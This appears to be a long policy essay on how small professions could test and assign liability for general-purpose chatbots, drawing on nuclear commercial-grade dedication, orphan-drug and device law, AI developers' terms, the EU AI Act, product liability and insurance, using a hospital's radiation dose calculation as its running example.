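American nuclear plants had a similar problem with spare parts in the 1970s. A set of federal rules called Appendix B required that parts on which a reactor's safety depended come from suppliers with a special quality assurance programme. While utilities were building many reactors, their orders were large enough to make such a programme worthwhile. By the mid-1970s the industry was moving to small orders of spare and replacement parts, and some suppliers gave up their nuclear programmes, according to EPRI's *Plant Engineering* (2014). EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, is a non-profit that does research for power companies.

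Plants could still buy ordinary commercial parts, but they had to establish that the parts were good enough, a process called commercial-grade dedication. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required this since 1978 before a plant relies on a commercial part for safety. The buyer, or a firm that specialises in this work, provides the assurance that the manufacturer no longer offers.

A buyer dedicating a part tests only its critical characteristics. To identify them, the buyer works out what the part has to do for safety, how it could fail to do it, and which properties would prevent those failures. For example, if a switch has to start an emergency pump when the pressure in a pipe falls to a certain level, its critical characteristics include the pressure at which it trips and its ability to carry the current in the pump's control circuit, but not the colour of its casing.

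The part number isn't a critical characteristic either, since it identifies a part but doesn't show that the part works. EPRI reports that some buyers had accepted parts solely on details like this. In 1995, the NRC's *Procurement of Commercial Grade Items by Nuclear Power Plant Licensees* added a definition to the agency's regulations that ties critical characteristics to the safety function. The rule also gave plants more flexibility in buying commercial parts.

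A buyer can verify critical characteristics by four methods, separately or in combination:

- **Tests and inspections** after delivery, such as lowering the pressure on the switch until it trips.
- **A survey of the supplier**, to see whether it has written controls over the characteristics that matter and whether its staff follow them.
- **Source verification**, in which the buyer's representative watches key stages of production.
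- **The performance record** of the part and its supplier, which helps the buyer decide how much other checking to do.

Engineers have to establish that the part's design suits the job before dedication begins, because none of these methods checks that.

Nuclear plants pay to test their own parts, but EPRI's guideline lets them share the cost of devising the procedure. EPRI describes how its joint committee with an industry group reviewed the rules, surveyed utilities, and visited plants and suppliers for the original guideline, published in 1988. NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Items for Use in Nuclear Power Plants* (2017) endorses the 2014 version with some exceptions, and the NRC issued a revised edition of its guide in 2024.

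There is less evidence on how well dedication works. NRC inspections in the early 1990s found weaknesses in the plants' programmes. EPRI also notes that inspectors and industry auditors have reported significantly more problems since 2007. Standards may have slipped, but the increase may also reflect the new inspection procedure the NRC issued in October 2007 and the spread of dedication to many more companies. The current version of that procedure, NRC's *Inspection of Commercial-Grade Dedication Programs* (2017), tells inspectors to look at how companies carry out dedication as well as at their written programmes. Neither the early inspections nor the later reports show how often a dedicated part failed when a reactor needed it.

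Nuclear plants pay for this testing because they can't legally rely on an undedicated commercial part for safety, and because a reactor sitting idle for lack of a switch loses far more than the tests cost. No comparable rule stops a physicist from using an untested chatbot, and a hospital loses little by going without one.

The NRC now proposes to loosen the underlying quality rules. In July 2026 it published a draft Appendix T, an optional alternative to Appendix B that would match requirements to each part's importance. The new appendix could also let the NRC drop some oversight of suppliers, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC's chairman said the commission aimed to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. NRC (2026) says the change would support "a more flexible supply chain". If the change brings suppliers back,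 plants may have fewer parts to dedicate.

### Software for designing plants

Engineers also design nuclear plants with commercial software that was not developed under the nuclear quality rules. In December 2016 the NRC issued a guide on such programs, *Acceptance of Commercial-Grade Design and Analysis Computer Programs for Nuclear Power Plants* (2016). It covers finite-element, piping and seismic analysis, among other uses (Jackson, *Regulatory Guide 1.231*, 2017). The detailed method is in EPRI's software guideline, *Plant Engineering* (2013).

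EPRI lets plants use software without dedicating it if they verify every result independently, for instance by hand calculation or with a proven program. Alternatively, they can verify the software in advance and rely on its results. An engineering standard quoted in EFCOG's *Safety Software QA Program Review Checklist* allows the same two options.

EPRI compares the choice to one in a machine shop. If inspectors can measure every finished part, they can catch the mistakes of an ordinary machine. If they can't, someone has to check that the machine is set up correctly and its drill bits are sound, perhaps before and after each production run.

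For software, the critical characteristics include accuracy, repeatability and the range of inputs over which the program works. The test cases have to match the calculations, inputs and computer system that the plant will use. The buyer also records the version and any patches, because a revised program needs a new evaluation. EPRI recognises that customers can rarely watch the development of commercial software. When the supplier won't open its records either, the plant has to rely more on testing.

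### Dedicating a chatbot

Suppose a hospital applied this procedure to a chatbot that its physicists use to calculate monitor units. The hospital would first define the chatbot's function, which might be to return a number within 1% of the correct one for one treatment machine and a fixed list of treatments. The dedication would not cover any other use.

The hospital would then list the ways the chatbot could fail. It might leave out the distance factor, misplace a decimal point, assume the wrong calibration set-up, or make up a missing depth without telling the physicist. The critical characteristics follow from this list. The chatbot has to be accurate over the department's whole range of depths and field sizes, give the same answer when asked again, and ask for any missing input. The hospital would then set a pass mark, such as no wrong answers in 3,000.

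So far the procedure works well, because it makes the hospital decide what it wants from the chatbot, which few users of a free chatbot are likely to have done. Choosing a method of verification is harder. A developer is unlikely to let a single hospital survey its controls, and nobody can watch a model's training after it has finished. The hospital can't use the performance record if it hasn't kept its chatbot sessions, and a newly released model has hardly any record.

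That leaves testing, which reveals less about a language model than about conventional software. A conventional program that applies the right factors at depths of 5 cm and 10 cm will almost certainly apply them at 7 cm, because it runs the same lines of code, so a few well-chosen cases can cover a wide range. A language model may include a factor when the physicist words the question one way and omit it when the wording changes. The hospital therefore has to ask many questions and apply the rule of three, and it may have to ask each question several times to measure repeatability.

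The model may also change after it passes. Developers retire models, sometimes update them under the same name, and don't always give free users the same version. Under EPRI's guideline, each revision would need a new evaluation, and no hospital would pay $225,000 every time. A hospital could instead use a fixed version for as long as the developer offers one, or run a downloadable model on its own computers. Either way, it would miss later improvements, including ones that reduce errors.

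Another difficulty is that a chatbot accepts almost any input. Design software has fields for particular quantities, whereas a physicist can give a chatbot a photograph, an incomplete question or an objection to its last answer. The hospital could build a form that accepts only the listed inputs and inserts them into a tested prompt. But the result would be close to a specialist product, and conventional software could probably do the same calculation more cheaply.

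EPRI's other option, checking every result, avoids nearly all of these problems. It requires no cooperation from the developer and still works when the model changes. But if the physicist checks by redoing the whole calculation by hand, the chatbot has saved very little time.

### The power industry's own test of language models

Nuclear regulators have begun to consider how their rules apply to AI. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a review found the NRC's guides on developing and buying safety-related software adequate for AI, though they may need complementary guidance. General-purpose models almost certainly require such guidance, because they can change without notice and their developers rarely allow inspection. The American, British and Canadian regulators wrote in a joint report that the speed of AI development is "somewhat antithetical to the slow and methodical change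 process" of the nuclear industry, according to MeriTalk.

EPRI has also spread the cost of testing language models across the industry, as it did for spare parts. Utilities are considering using the models to answer engineering questions and draft procedures, according to EPRI Journal, but general benchmarks are a poor guide to how well models do such tasks. EPRI says it therefore had 94 experts write and review questions in 35 areas of power engineering. The test has multiple-choice and open-ended parts, and EPRI runs it several times to see how much each model's results vary.

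The first results came out in December 2025. The American Public Power Association reported that accuracy on open-ended questions could fall below 50% in some cases. Newer models may well do better, and *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* adds results as EPRI evaluates them. The industry therefore pays for the test repeatedly, as would any profession that wanted current results.

Even an industry-wide test has few questions on each small field. EPRI's electric-sector benchmark has more than 2,100 questions, according to Electrical India's *EPRI Publishes First Electric Sector Benchmarking Results of Public LLMs*, or about 60 for each of its 35 areas if they are evenly spread. A model that answered all 60 correctly could still have an error rate of up to 5% in that area. EPRI would need about 3,000 questions per area, or 105,000 in all, to lower that limit to 0.1%.

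The nuclear industry also shares an AI assistant, which EPRI presented as a pilot in March 2026. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) labels its screenshots "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT". In August the assistant became available to all commercial plants that belong to EPRI and two other industry bodies, according to iGrow News (2026). It answers questions with citations and finds records of earlier problems at other plants. An engineer can check an answer by opening the document it cites, so this use needs much less assurance than calculating whether a pipe will hold.

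### The Orphan Drug Act

Makers of drugs for rare diseases have the same problem as small professions, because a drug with few buyers still needs expensive trials. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 tries to solve this by increasing the reward for developing these drugs. It covers diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, and more common ones if the company can't expect to recover its costs from American sales.

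A company that wins approval for a rare-disease drug gets seven years of exclusivity, during which the FDA generally may not approve the same drug from a competitor for the same use. If it owes enough tax, the company can also subtract a quarter of the cost of its clinical trials from its tax bill, down from half until 2017. It must still show that the drug is safe and effective, although the FDA often accepts smaller trials when there are few patients. Taxpayers pay for part of the testing, and patients and insurers pay for much of the rest through higher prices.

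In the decade before the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, companies brought fewer than ten drugs for rare diseases to market. By the end of 2022, the FDA had approved orphan drugs for 392 rare diseases (Fermaglich and Miller, 2023). Some of these drugs would have come anyway, because genetics and biotechnology advanced over those forty years. There are thousands of rare diseases, and the great majority still have no approved drug.

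In *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Yin (2008) tried to separate the effect of the law from general progress. He found that the law led to a lasting increase in new clinical trials for the more common rare diseases, but had a much more limited effect for the rarest ones. Incentives of this kind do least for the smallest groups because a company still needs enough customers to recover the trial costs that a tax credit doesn't cover, and seven years without competition are worth little if hardly anyone needs the drug.

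Critics also accuse companies of using the Act for drugs that were already profitable. In *Drugmakers Manipulate Orphan Drug Rules To Create Prized Monopolies* (2017), Kaiser Health News found that more than 70 of about 450 orphan drugs had first won approval for the mass market, including the cholesterol drug Crestor and the arthritis drug Humira. A mass-market drug may also help people with a rare disease, and somebody has to test it for them, so this isn't always abuse. But the subsidy is harder to justify when the company could have paid for the trials from existing sales.

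High prices are the other main complaint. For years a small company, Jacobus, gave an unapproved drug free to patients with Lambert-Eaton syndrome, a rare muscle disease. Another company, Catalyst, then ran trials of a nearly identical drug, won approval in 2018, and set a list price of $375,000 a year. The trials gave doctors better evidence about a treatment patients were already taking, but the market exclusivity Catalyst earned by running them drove up the price.

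### The Humanitarian Device Exemption

American law also lowers the amount of evidence required for some medical devices. Congress created the Humanitarian Device Exemption in 1990 for conditions that affected fewer than 4,000 people in the United States a year, and raised the limit to 8,000 in 2016. The maker has to show that the device poses no unreasonable or significant risk and that its probable benefit outweighs the risk of harm, but doesn't have to prove that it is effective. The equivalent in testing a model would be to show that the error rate is below 1% instead of below 0.1%, which would cut the cost from $225,000 to $22,500.

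The exemption also requires that no comparable approved device be available, and a hospital committee usually has to agree before doctors use the device. The maker generally may not charge more than its costs, and most exceptions are for devices that treat children. The limit on profit discourages companies from seeking the exemption merely to avoid trials, but it also gives them little reason to develop a device. The FDA has granted only a few exemptions a year.

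In 2009 the FDA granted the exemption to a brain stimulator for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Fins and colleagues (2011) called this a misuse of the exemption, because there were enough patients for a trial and the decision let the manufacturer sell the device without one.

The Wingspan stent, which holds open narrowed arteries in the brain, shows how much a small study can miss. The FDA granted it an exemption in 2005 after a study of 45 patients. Doctors treated 44 of them with the stent, and two (4.5%) had a stroke in the treated area or died within 30 days. With so few patients, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 14%, so the study could not rule out a risk about three times the observed rate.

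Chimowitz and colleagues (2011) later compared the stent with intensive drug treatment in 451 patients. Within 30 days, 14.7% of patients assigned to the stent had a stroke or died, compared with 5.8% of those who received only drugs and health advice. The researchers stopped enrolling patients early, and in 2012 the FDA restricted the stent to a much narrower group. The US National Institutes of Health had funded the trial, so taxpayers paid for much of the evidence that the manufacturer had not been required to provide.

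## Who answers for an error today

Suppose the free chatbot leaves out the distance factor, the physicist uses its number, and nobody repeats the calculation. The patient then gets 3% too much radiation at every session. The developer, the physicist, the hospital or an insurer could in principle have to answer for the mistake, but it would usually be the hospital and its insurer, and only if someone noticed the error and could prove that it did harm.

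### What the developers' terms allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set conditions on professional advice, but none lists engineering advice by name. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bars customers from offering others AI tools that give "tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement. The 2025 wording, which Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* quotes, covered any provision of such advice and gave legal and medical advice as examples. The new wording drops the examples and applies to people who build or offer tools, which a physicist who asks ChatGPT a question for work isn't doing.

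In the United States, engineers generally need a licence to offer their services to the public, so the rule would cover a company selling homeowners an AI tool that designs beams. Only a few states license medical physicists, so it is doubtful that the rule covers radiotherapy calculations in the others. OpenAI also requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in areas like medicine, law, critical infrastructure and "product safety components". A physicist who reads the answer before using it has arguably met that condition, even without checking the number.

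Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is stricter. A qualified person must review any high-risk recommendation before passing it on as advice or acting on it, and the individual concerned must be told that AI helped produce it. Medical recommendations to adjust a treatment, "including dose", count as high-risk. The reviewer needs any licence the law requires and "the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field". Taken literally, this would disqualify many licensed doctors as reviewers when they ask about diseases outside their specialty.

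Anthropic's high-risk rules exempt internal analysis that isn't itself the advice delivered, as well as cases in which the model only applies "a fixed rule, formula, or algorithm" and makes no judgment about the individual. A monitor-unit calculation might qualify for either exemption, so it is unclear whether the hospital would have to tell the patient about Claude. In 2025 the rules covered only output that consumers see, according to Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update*. The current rules apply to anyone who uses Claude to make such a recommendation.

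Engineering advice is not among Anthropic's 11 high-risk areas. The company has separate rules for equipment that acts on a model's output without human approval, including machines that expose people to radiation and industrial plant that could injure workers. Neither set of rules covers an engineer who copies a wrong force from Claude into a drawing.

Google tells American users in its *Terms of Service* (2026) not to rely on its services for medical, legal, financial "or other professional advice" unless the terms of a particular service permit it. Engineering advice presumably falls under "other". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) requires human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights in fields such as healthcare and law, but it does not name engineering either.

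Google has set a stricter rule for programmers who build their own tools on its models. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) banned any use "in clinical practice". The version dated 23 March 2026 still restricts clinical use, according to an automated summary, ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*. A hospital that built a carefully tested dose-calculation form on Gemini would probably break its contract, while a physicist who asked the ordinary Gemini app for the same calculation would only have ignored a warning.

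These terms shift legal risk to users, according to lawyers cited in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. But the injured patient never agreed to them, so they can't take away the patient's claims. They matter more if the user tries to recover money from the developer. Google limits its total liability to $200 or the user's fees for the past 12 months, whichever is greater. A subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, unless the law overrides the limit or Google was grossly negligent. Business users must also cover Google's costs if a third party sues over their unlawful use of the service or their breach of the terms.

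### Intended purpose in medical device law

A company that sells American hospitals a program for calculating monitor units needs FDA clearance for it as a medical device. OpenAI does not need clearance for a chatbot that will do the same calculation, because device law depends on what the maker intends the product for. American regulators infer that intent from evidence such as the maker's claims, advertising and product design. In the European Union, the intended purpose is what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions or in sales material.

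A chatbot version offered to doctors is closer to being a medical device in law, but American law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify for the exemption, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information and make recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for them independently. A product that advises patients directly on treatment does not qualify.

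The FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. It still treats software for emergencies differently, and Weissman and colleagues found that chatbots can function as emergency software without any change in their stated purpose.

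European makers of medical devices have to manage risk in a sequence that starts from the intended use. They list what could go wrong in that use, estimate how likely and how serious each hazard is, add safeguards, and monitor the product after sale, including any off-label use. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* that this sequence breaks down even for language models built for medicine. Their example is a tool that helps general practitioners decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms of lung cancer. If a doctor asks it to rule out a lung abscess, it may well answer, and the doctor is then using it for something its maker never assessed.

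That maker would at least have to watch for such questions and reconsider the risks. The developer of a general chatbot with no stated medical purpose has no such duty under device law, so nobody has to find out how often physicists ask it for doses or how often its answers are wrong.

A European hospital can make a device for its own patients without going through the full approval process, but it must document why no equivalent product on the market would meet those patients' needs well enough. Companies already sell software for checking monitor units, so a hospital would struggle to justify building its own checker on a chatbot.

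### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a user can take on the legal duties of an AI system's maker by changing the system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. This applies to general-purpose systems too. The duties include managing risks, keeping technical documentation and showing that the system is accurate enough for its purpose.

A start-up that turns a general-purpose model into a dose calculator and sells it to hospitals has clearly changed the model's purpose. The calculator would be a medical device that needs outside assessment, which makes it high-risk under the Act. A physicist who types in a single question probably hasn't changed the system's purpose, but the Act sets no threshold for how much use would change it. A hospital that tells all its physicists to use the chatbot for doses is somewhere between these two cases.

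Law and structural engineering mostly fall outside the Act's high-risk categories. These include AI that helps judges research or interpret the law, but not AI that helps lawyers write court filings. They also include AI used as a safety component in operating water, gas or electricity supplies, but not AI used to design ordinary buildings. An engineer could therefore use a chatbot to design every beam in a block of flats without triggering Article 25.

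When Article 25 applies, the original developer stops being the legal provider of that system. The developer must still give the new provider the information and technical access needed to comply, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Google's ban on clinical use may count as such a statement. If so, the start-up would have all the duties of a provider but no right under Article 25 to the information it needs to fulfil them.

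The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to move those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Once the rules apply, regulators will enforce them through orders and fines, but an injured patient will have to seek compensation under a different law.

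### Suing the developer

Patients in the EU may be able to rely on the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract, so a limit like Google's $200 would not bind the patient.

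A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Unlike device law, this test requires courts to consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use as well as the use its maker intended. A developer can easily foresee that doctors will ask chatbots medical questions. Dose calculation by physicists is less obvious, but surveys and published tests make it harder to call unforeseeable. A general warning to check the answers isn't enough to make a defective product safe.

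The patient would still have a difficult case. A court might decide that nobody is entitled to expect correct radiation doses from a free general-purpose chatbot. The developer could also argue that the chatbot only supplied information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a reader who had followed a newspaper health column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The correct time was two to five minutes, and she suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. It is unclear whether judges will treat a chatbot's answer more like the column or more like a faulty calculator's output.

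If the patient proves a defect, the physicist's failure to check will not reduce what the developer owes the patient, although the developer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital. Judges can order the developer to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume that there was a defect or that it caused the harm, but the patient still has to show that this is likely.

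The directive covers injury, some property damage and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. Someone hurt when a badly designed floor collapses could therefore try to claim from the chatbot's developer, but a client who loses a lawsuit because of an invented precedent could not.

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over Character.AI, a companion chatbot, to proceed, but the parties later settled. If a professional relied on a chatbot's wrong answer, the developer would probably also argue that the professional should have caught the mistake. Courts accept a similar argument about prescription drugs, whose manufacturers usually have to warn only the doctor. But that warning has to describe the risks the manufacturer knows or should know about. "Check important information"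 helps a physicist much less than a warning that the model leaves out a particular correction, and a developer can give that specific warning only after someone has tested for the omission.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

American states are using consumer protection law instead. On 14 October 2026, Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. Iowa alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

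Iowa's complaint is partly about missing warnings and restrictions, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). The complaint cites a case in which parents say ChatGPT told their teenage son that he could safely take a combination of drugs, which killed him. Iowa's attorney general said the states sued separately so that each could use its own consumer fraud law. Florida had already made similar allegations about medical advice in June, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (EPIC, 2026).

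None of the medical allegations in these reports concerns advice to a doctor or physicist. The suits centre on whether OpenAI misled ordinary people about how safe ChatGPT is, and professionals would find it harder to argue that they didn't know its limits. But if the states win, a court could order clearer warnings or tighter restrictions, which might affect professionals too.

Private suits also mostly involve people who asked a model on their own behalf. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that a man named Scott asked ChatGPT-4o whether he should go to hospital about tenderness in his groin, and that it told him this was "not something dangerous" hours before a medical emergency. No doctor stood between him and ChatGPT who could have caught the alleged mistake or shared the blame for it.

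### The professional's duty to check

When a professional uses the answer, most of the responsibility falls on that person or their employer. *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers* (Webber and Newkirk, 2026) goes further, assigning responsibility for AI errors to the professional or business relying on them, not to the developer. Webber and Newkirk are accounting academics, and their main example is a tax case in which a lawyer cited four precedents, three of them apparently invented by AI. Their rule fits that case and *Mata*, where the judge fined the lawyers and their firm, but it is too broad for injuries in the EU after 9 December.

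The main guidance for American lawyers is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024. It is advisory because the states license lawyers, but it applies rules that most states have adopted in some form. Lawyers must understand roughly what an AI tool can and can't do, and check its output as closely as the tool and the task require.

The opinion gives an example in which a test replaces some of the checking. If a lawyer wants AI summaries of many long contracts, and has already compared the tool's summaries of a smaller set with the contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer need not necessarily read every remaining contract. This is sensible, but the opinion doesn't specify how large the smaller set should be, and a couple of dozen good summaries would prove little.

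American engineers take responsibility for drawings and calculations by putting their professional seal on them. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids them to seal work that is outside their competence or that they did not direct and control. The engineer with the propped beam could not defend a wrong connection by blaming ChatGPT, any more than by blaming a junior colleague. But most states bar claims against designers a fixed number of years after a building is finished, often around ten. If the error first shows when the floor carries its full load in year 15, the owner may have to pay for the repair.

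In medicine, a patient who sues for negligence has to show that the care was worse than a reasonably competent professional would have provided, and that this caused the injury. The patient doesn't have to prove that anyone used a chatbot. Skipping an independent check that the profession recommends would be strong evidence of negligence, wherever the number being checked came from. The hospital usually pays for the mistakes of a physicist it employs.

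A doctor who follows a chatbot's unusual advice takes a greater legal risk than one who follows accepted practice, even if the advice is better on average. Doctors are therefore safest legally when they follow a chatbot only where its advice matches accepted practice, but for rare diseases there may be no accepted practice.

The claim over the missing distance factor would probably fail on causation. Suppose, using invented rates, that a 3% overdose raises the rate of a serious complication from 10% to 12%. Out of 100 overdosed patients, 12 would have the complication, but ten of them would have had it anyway. Each of the 12 could show only a one in six chance that the overdose was to blame. Courts normally require more than one in two, so all 12 would lose, including the two whom the error injured.

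### What insurers exclude

Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies, but the exclusions are often narrower than headlines suggest. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI. These exclusions apply to general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover accidents such as a visitor's fall. Professionals normally insure their own mistakes under separate malpractice or professional liability policies, which Verisk's exclusions don't change.

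The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much wider exclusion for policies that include professional liability. It removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. An engineer whose policy has this exclusion might have no cover for a wrong load if a chatbot played any part in calculating it. Nobody appears to publish how many policies contain the exclusion, so it is only weak evidence that professionals in general are losing cover.

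Many professional liability policies don't mention AI, so the insurer would usually treat a wrong dose from a chatbot like any other wrong dose. Shadow AI creates a less obvious risk, because insurers can ask about AI use before they sell or renew a policy. A hospital that doesn't know about its physicists' free chatbot accounts might honestly answer that they don't use chatbots. Depending on the policy and local law, the insurer might later dispute a claim because the hospital's answer was wrong.

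### Paying for harm and paying for tests

If the patient can prove negligence and injury, the hospital or its insurer pays, and other hospitals share the cost through their premiums. Otherwise the patient bears the loss and may never learn of the error. An engineer's insurer may pay for a faulty beam; if it doesn't, the engineer's firm or the building's owner does. Developers of general-purpose models have so far rarely had to pay for mistakes that professionals passed on, though the new directive could change this in Europe.

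A court can award damages to a patient harmed by a chatbot's wrong answer without anyone testing whether the chatbot is safe enough, and a physicist at another hospital may get the same wrong answer the next day. Lawyers, engineers and doctors have a duty to check their work, but they can meet it by checking individual answers without testing the model. Medical device law and the AI Act require testing, but only for products whose purpose brings them within scope.

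The terms of use don't prevent a profession from organising a test. OpenAI expressly permits "model evaluation and benchmarking". But a test worth buying for a whole profession can cost a single hospital far more than it would save that hospital in claims, and the liability rules don't require hospitals to share the cost.

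## Who should pay for testing in small fields

Suppose 100 hospitals use the same chatbot to calculate monitor units, and it leaves out the distance factor. The mistake costs each hospital $5,000 a year in claims and repeated work, or $500,000 in all. A $22,500 test of 300 answers would expose the mistake, and the hospitals could then avoid it. Together they would save about 22 times the cost of the test in the first year. But no hospital would buy the test alone, because it would spend $22,500 to save $5,000 a year.

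The figures are invented, but the problem is standard in economics. A published test result is a public good, because one hospital can use it without leaving less for the others, and nobody can easily stop hospitals that didn't pay from using it. If all 100 hospitals shared the cost, each would pay $225, but any one of them would do even better by letting the other 99 pay.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) expresses this as a formula. If a test is worth V to everyone and costs C, society should keep improving it as long as V − C grows. Whoever pays for the test receives only a share α of its value, and so tries to maximise αV − C. In the example, α is 1/100. A hospital acting alone would stop spending once another dollar of testing brought the 100 hospitals less than $100 in total, although any dollar that brought them more than $1 would have been worth spending.

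Lawyers and economists also ask who is the cheapest cost avoider, meaning whoever could prevent a harm at the lowest cost. If that party has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to prevent it. In the example, the developer could retrain the model or add a warning, but first it would have to find out about one correction among the thousands that specialists use. The physicists know about the correction but not that this chatbot omits it. Finding the mistake is therefore the expensive part. Once somebody publishes a test, the hospitals can avoid the harm at almost no cost by switching to a model that gets these calculations right, as GPT-6 Astra did.

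### Developers

Sharkey (2024) argues in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that developers should pay for testing. She wants AI to be treated like drugs, with safety review before release and developers open to lawsuits afterwards. She argues that the prospect of paying damages leads companies to test their products and monitor them after sale.

In one of Sharkey's examples, a manufacturer sold a "bare metal" turbine, to which asbestos parts from another company were later added. Workers exposed to the asbestos sued the turbine's maker for failing to warn them, and the US Supreme Court ruled that it could be liable. Sharkey reads the ruling as a cheapest-avoider argument, since the turbine's maker would often be better placed than the parts maker to warn about the finished machine. A developer might similarly have to warn about dangers that arise only when customers use its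 model for a particular purpose.

The precedent is weaker for off-label use than for turbines. The Court limited the duty to products that need the added part, and to dangers that the maker has no reason to think users will recognise. ChatGPT works without being used to calculate radiation doses, and a physicist should know that chatbots make mistakes.

Developers can also spread the cost across many subscribers. Testing four models a year in each of 100 small fields, at $225,000 a test, would cost $90 million a year. A developer with 50 million paying subscribers could cover that by charging each of them $1.80 more a year.

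A developer can hire experts, as OpenAI did for HealthBench, but it can't foresee every use. It would also be grading its own models. Esposito and Zhang point out that a company can get a flattering result without falsifying any scores. It can choose which skills to test and when to retire questions its models get wrong, and it gains more by doing so when more depends on the score.

Liability may even discourage testing. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to make developers less willing to investigate and disclose poorly understood risks. A company that has found the missing distance factor can no longer say it didn't know. Sharkey expects lawsuits to bring such information out, but that depends on somebody noticing the harm. In a small field, where a 3% overdose may go unnoticed, Ramakrishnan's worry seems more serious. A duty to pay for tests that somebody else runs would avoid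 this problem, because the developer could no longer stay ignorant by choosing not to investigate.

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, instead proposes licensing the engineers who build commercial AI and having them develop standards for each domain. She cites the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced for COVID-19, some within four weeks, none of which proved ready for patients. But those tools had a stated medical purpose, whereas a licensed engineer working on a general-purpose model would still have no particular reason to think of radiotherapy.

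The American Medical Association (AMA), the main association of physicians in the US, doesn't hold developers responsible for everything. Its *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* says that whoever is "best positioned" to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm should be liable. For autonomous systems that screen, diagnose or treat patients, it names the developer. A chatbot that advises a doctor isn't autonomous, and the AMA accepts that physicians are responsible for choosing their tools. It also considers clinical experts the best judges of whether a tool is medically valid, which is a reason for someone other than the developer to write the test.

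### Hospitals and firms

Deployers know what they want a model to do, and they choose whether to rely on it. In October 2024, about 80 members of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American non-profit that develops good practice for AI in healthcare, met to discuss who should pay for testing. One doctor from a large academic hospital said the buyer should pay, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*. Hospitals already pay to try out new products, and a developer that pays for a test may expect a stamp of approval in return.

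Some large hospitals do this work themselves. Mello (2025) told Congress that the Stanford laboratory she co-directs evaluates the risks of AI tools proposed for Stanford's hospitals and clinics, which care for more than a million patients a year. Few deployers have a comparable laboratory. The American Heart Association (2025) cites a survey in which only 61% of hospitals using predictive AI had validated it on their own data before using it, and fewer than half had tested it for bias. Hospitals also can't test tools they don't know about, such as a free chatbot that their physicists use without telling anyone.

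According to *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024), AI has to fit into existing methods of paying for care, so it usually adds to a hospital's costs. Hospitals also repeat one another's evaluations. A participant at the CHAI meeting guessed that they might together spend hundreds of millions of dollars evaluating a single technology, with each evaluation only as good as one hospital could afford.

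Local testing is still necessary, because the right answer can depend on how a department calibrates its machine. But it can be very cheap if the hospital knows what to look for. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the distance factor in 19 of 20 problems. If a hospital asked such a model three independent questions that needed the factor, the chance of three correct answers would be 1 in 8,000 (0.05³). The test would cost $225 at half an hour of an expert's time per answer. A small hospital could afford many such tests if someone else published a list of known mistakes.

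### Professional bodies

Radiologists have the most developed system of any profession for sharing evidence about AI. The American College of Radiology (ACR)'s Assess-AI registry tracks AI products for medical images after hospitals start using them. Hospitals send in the AI's results, the radiologists' reports and some details of each scan, without patients' names, according to AHRA's *ARCH-AI Assess-AI Helping Hospital Administrators Advance Responsible AI in Medical Imaging*. A hospital can then compare its results with those of others using AI for the same task. ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* lists 12 supported uses, including bleeding in the skull, collapsed lungs and broken necks.

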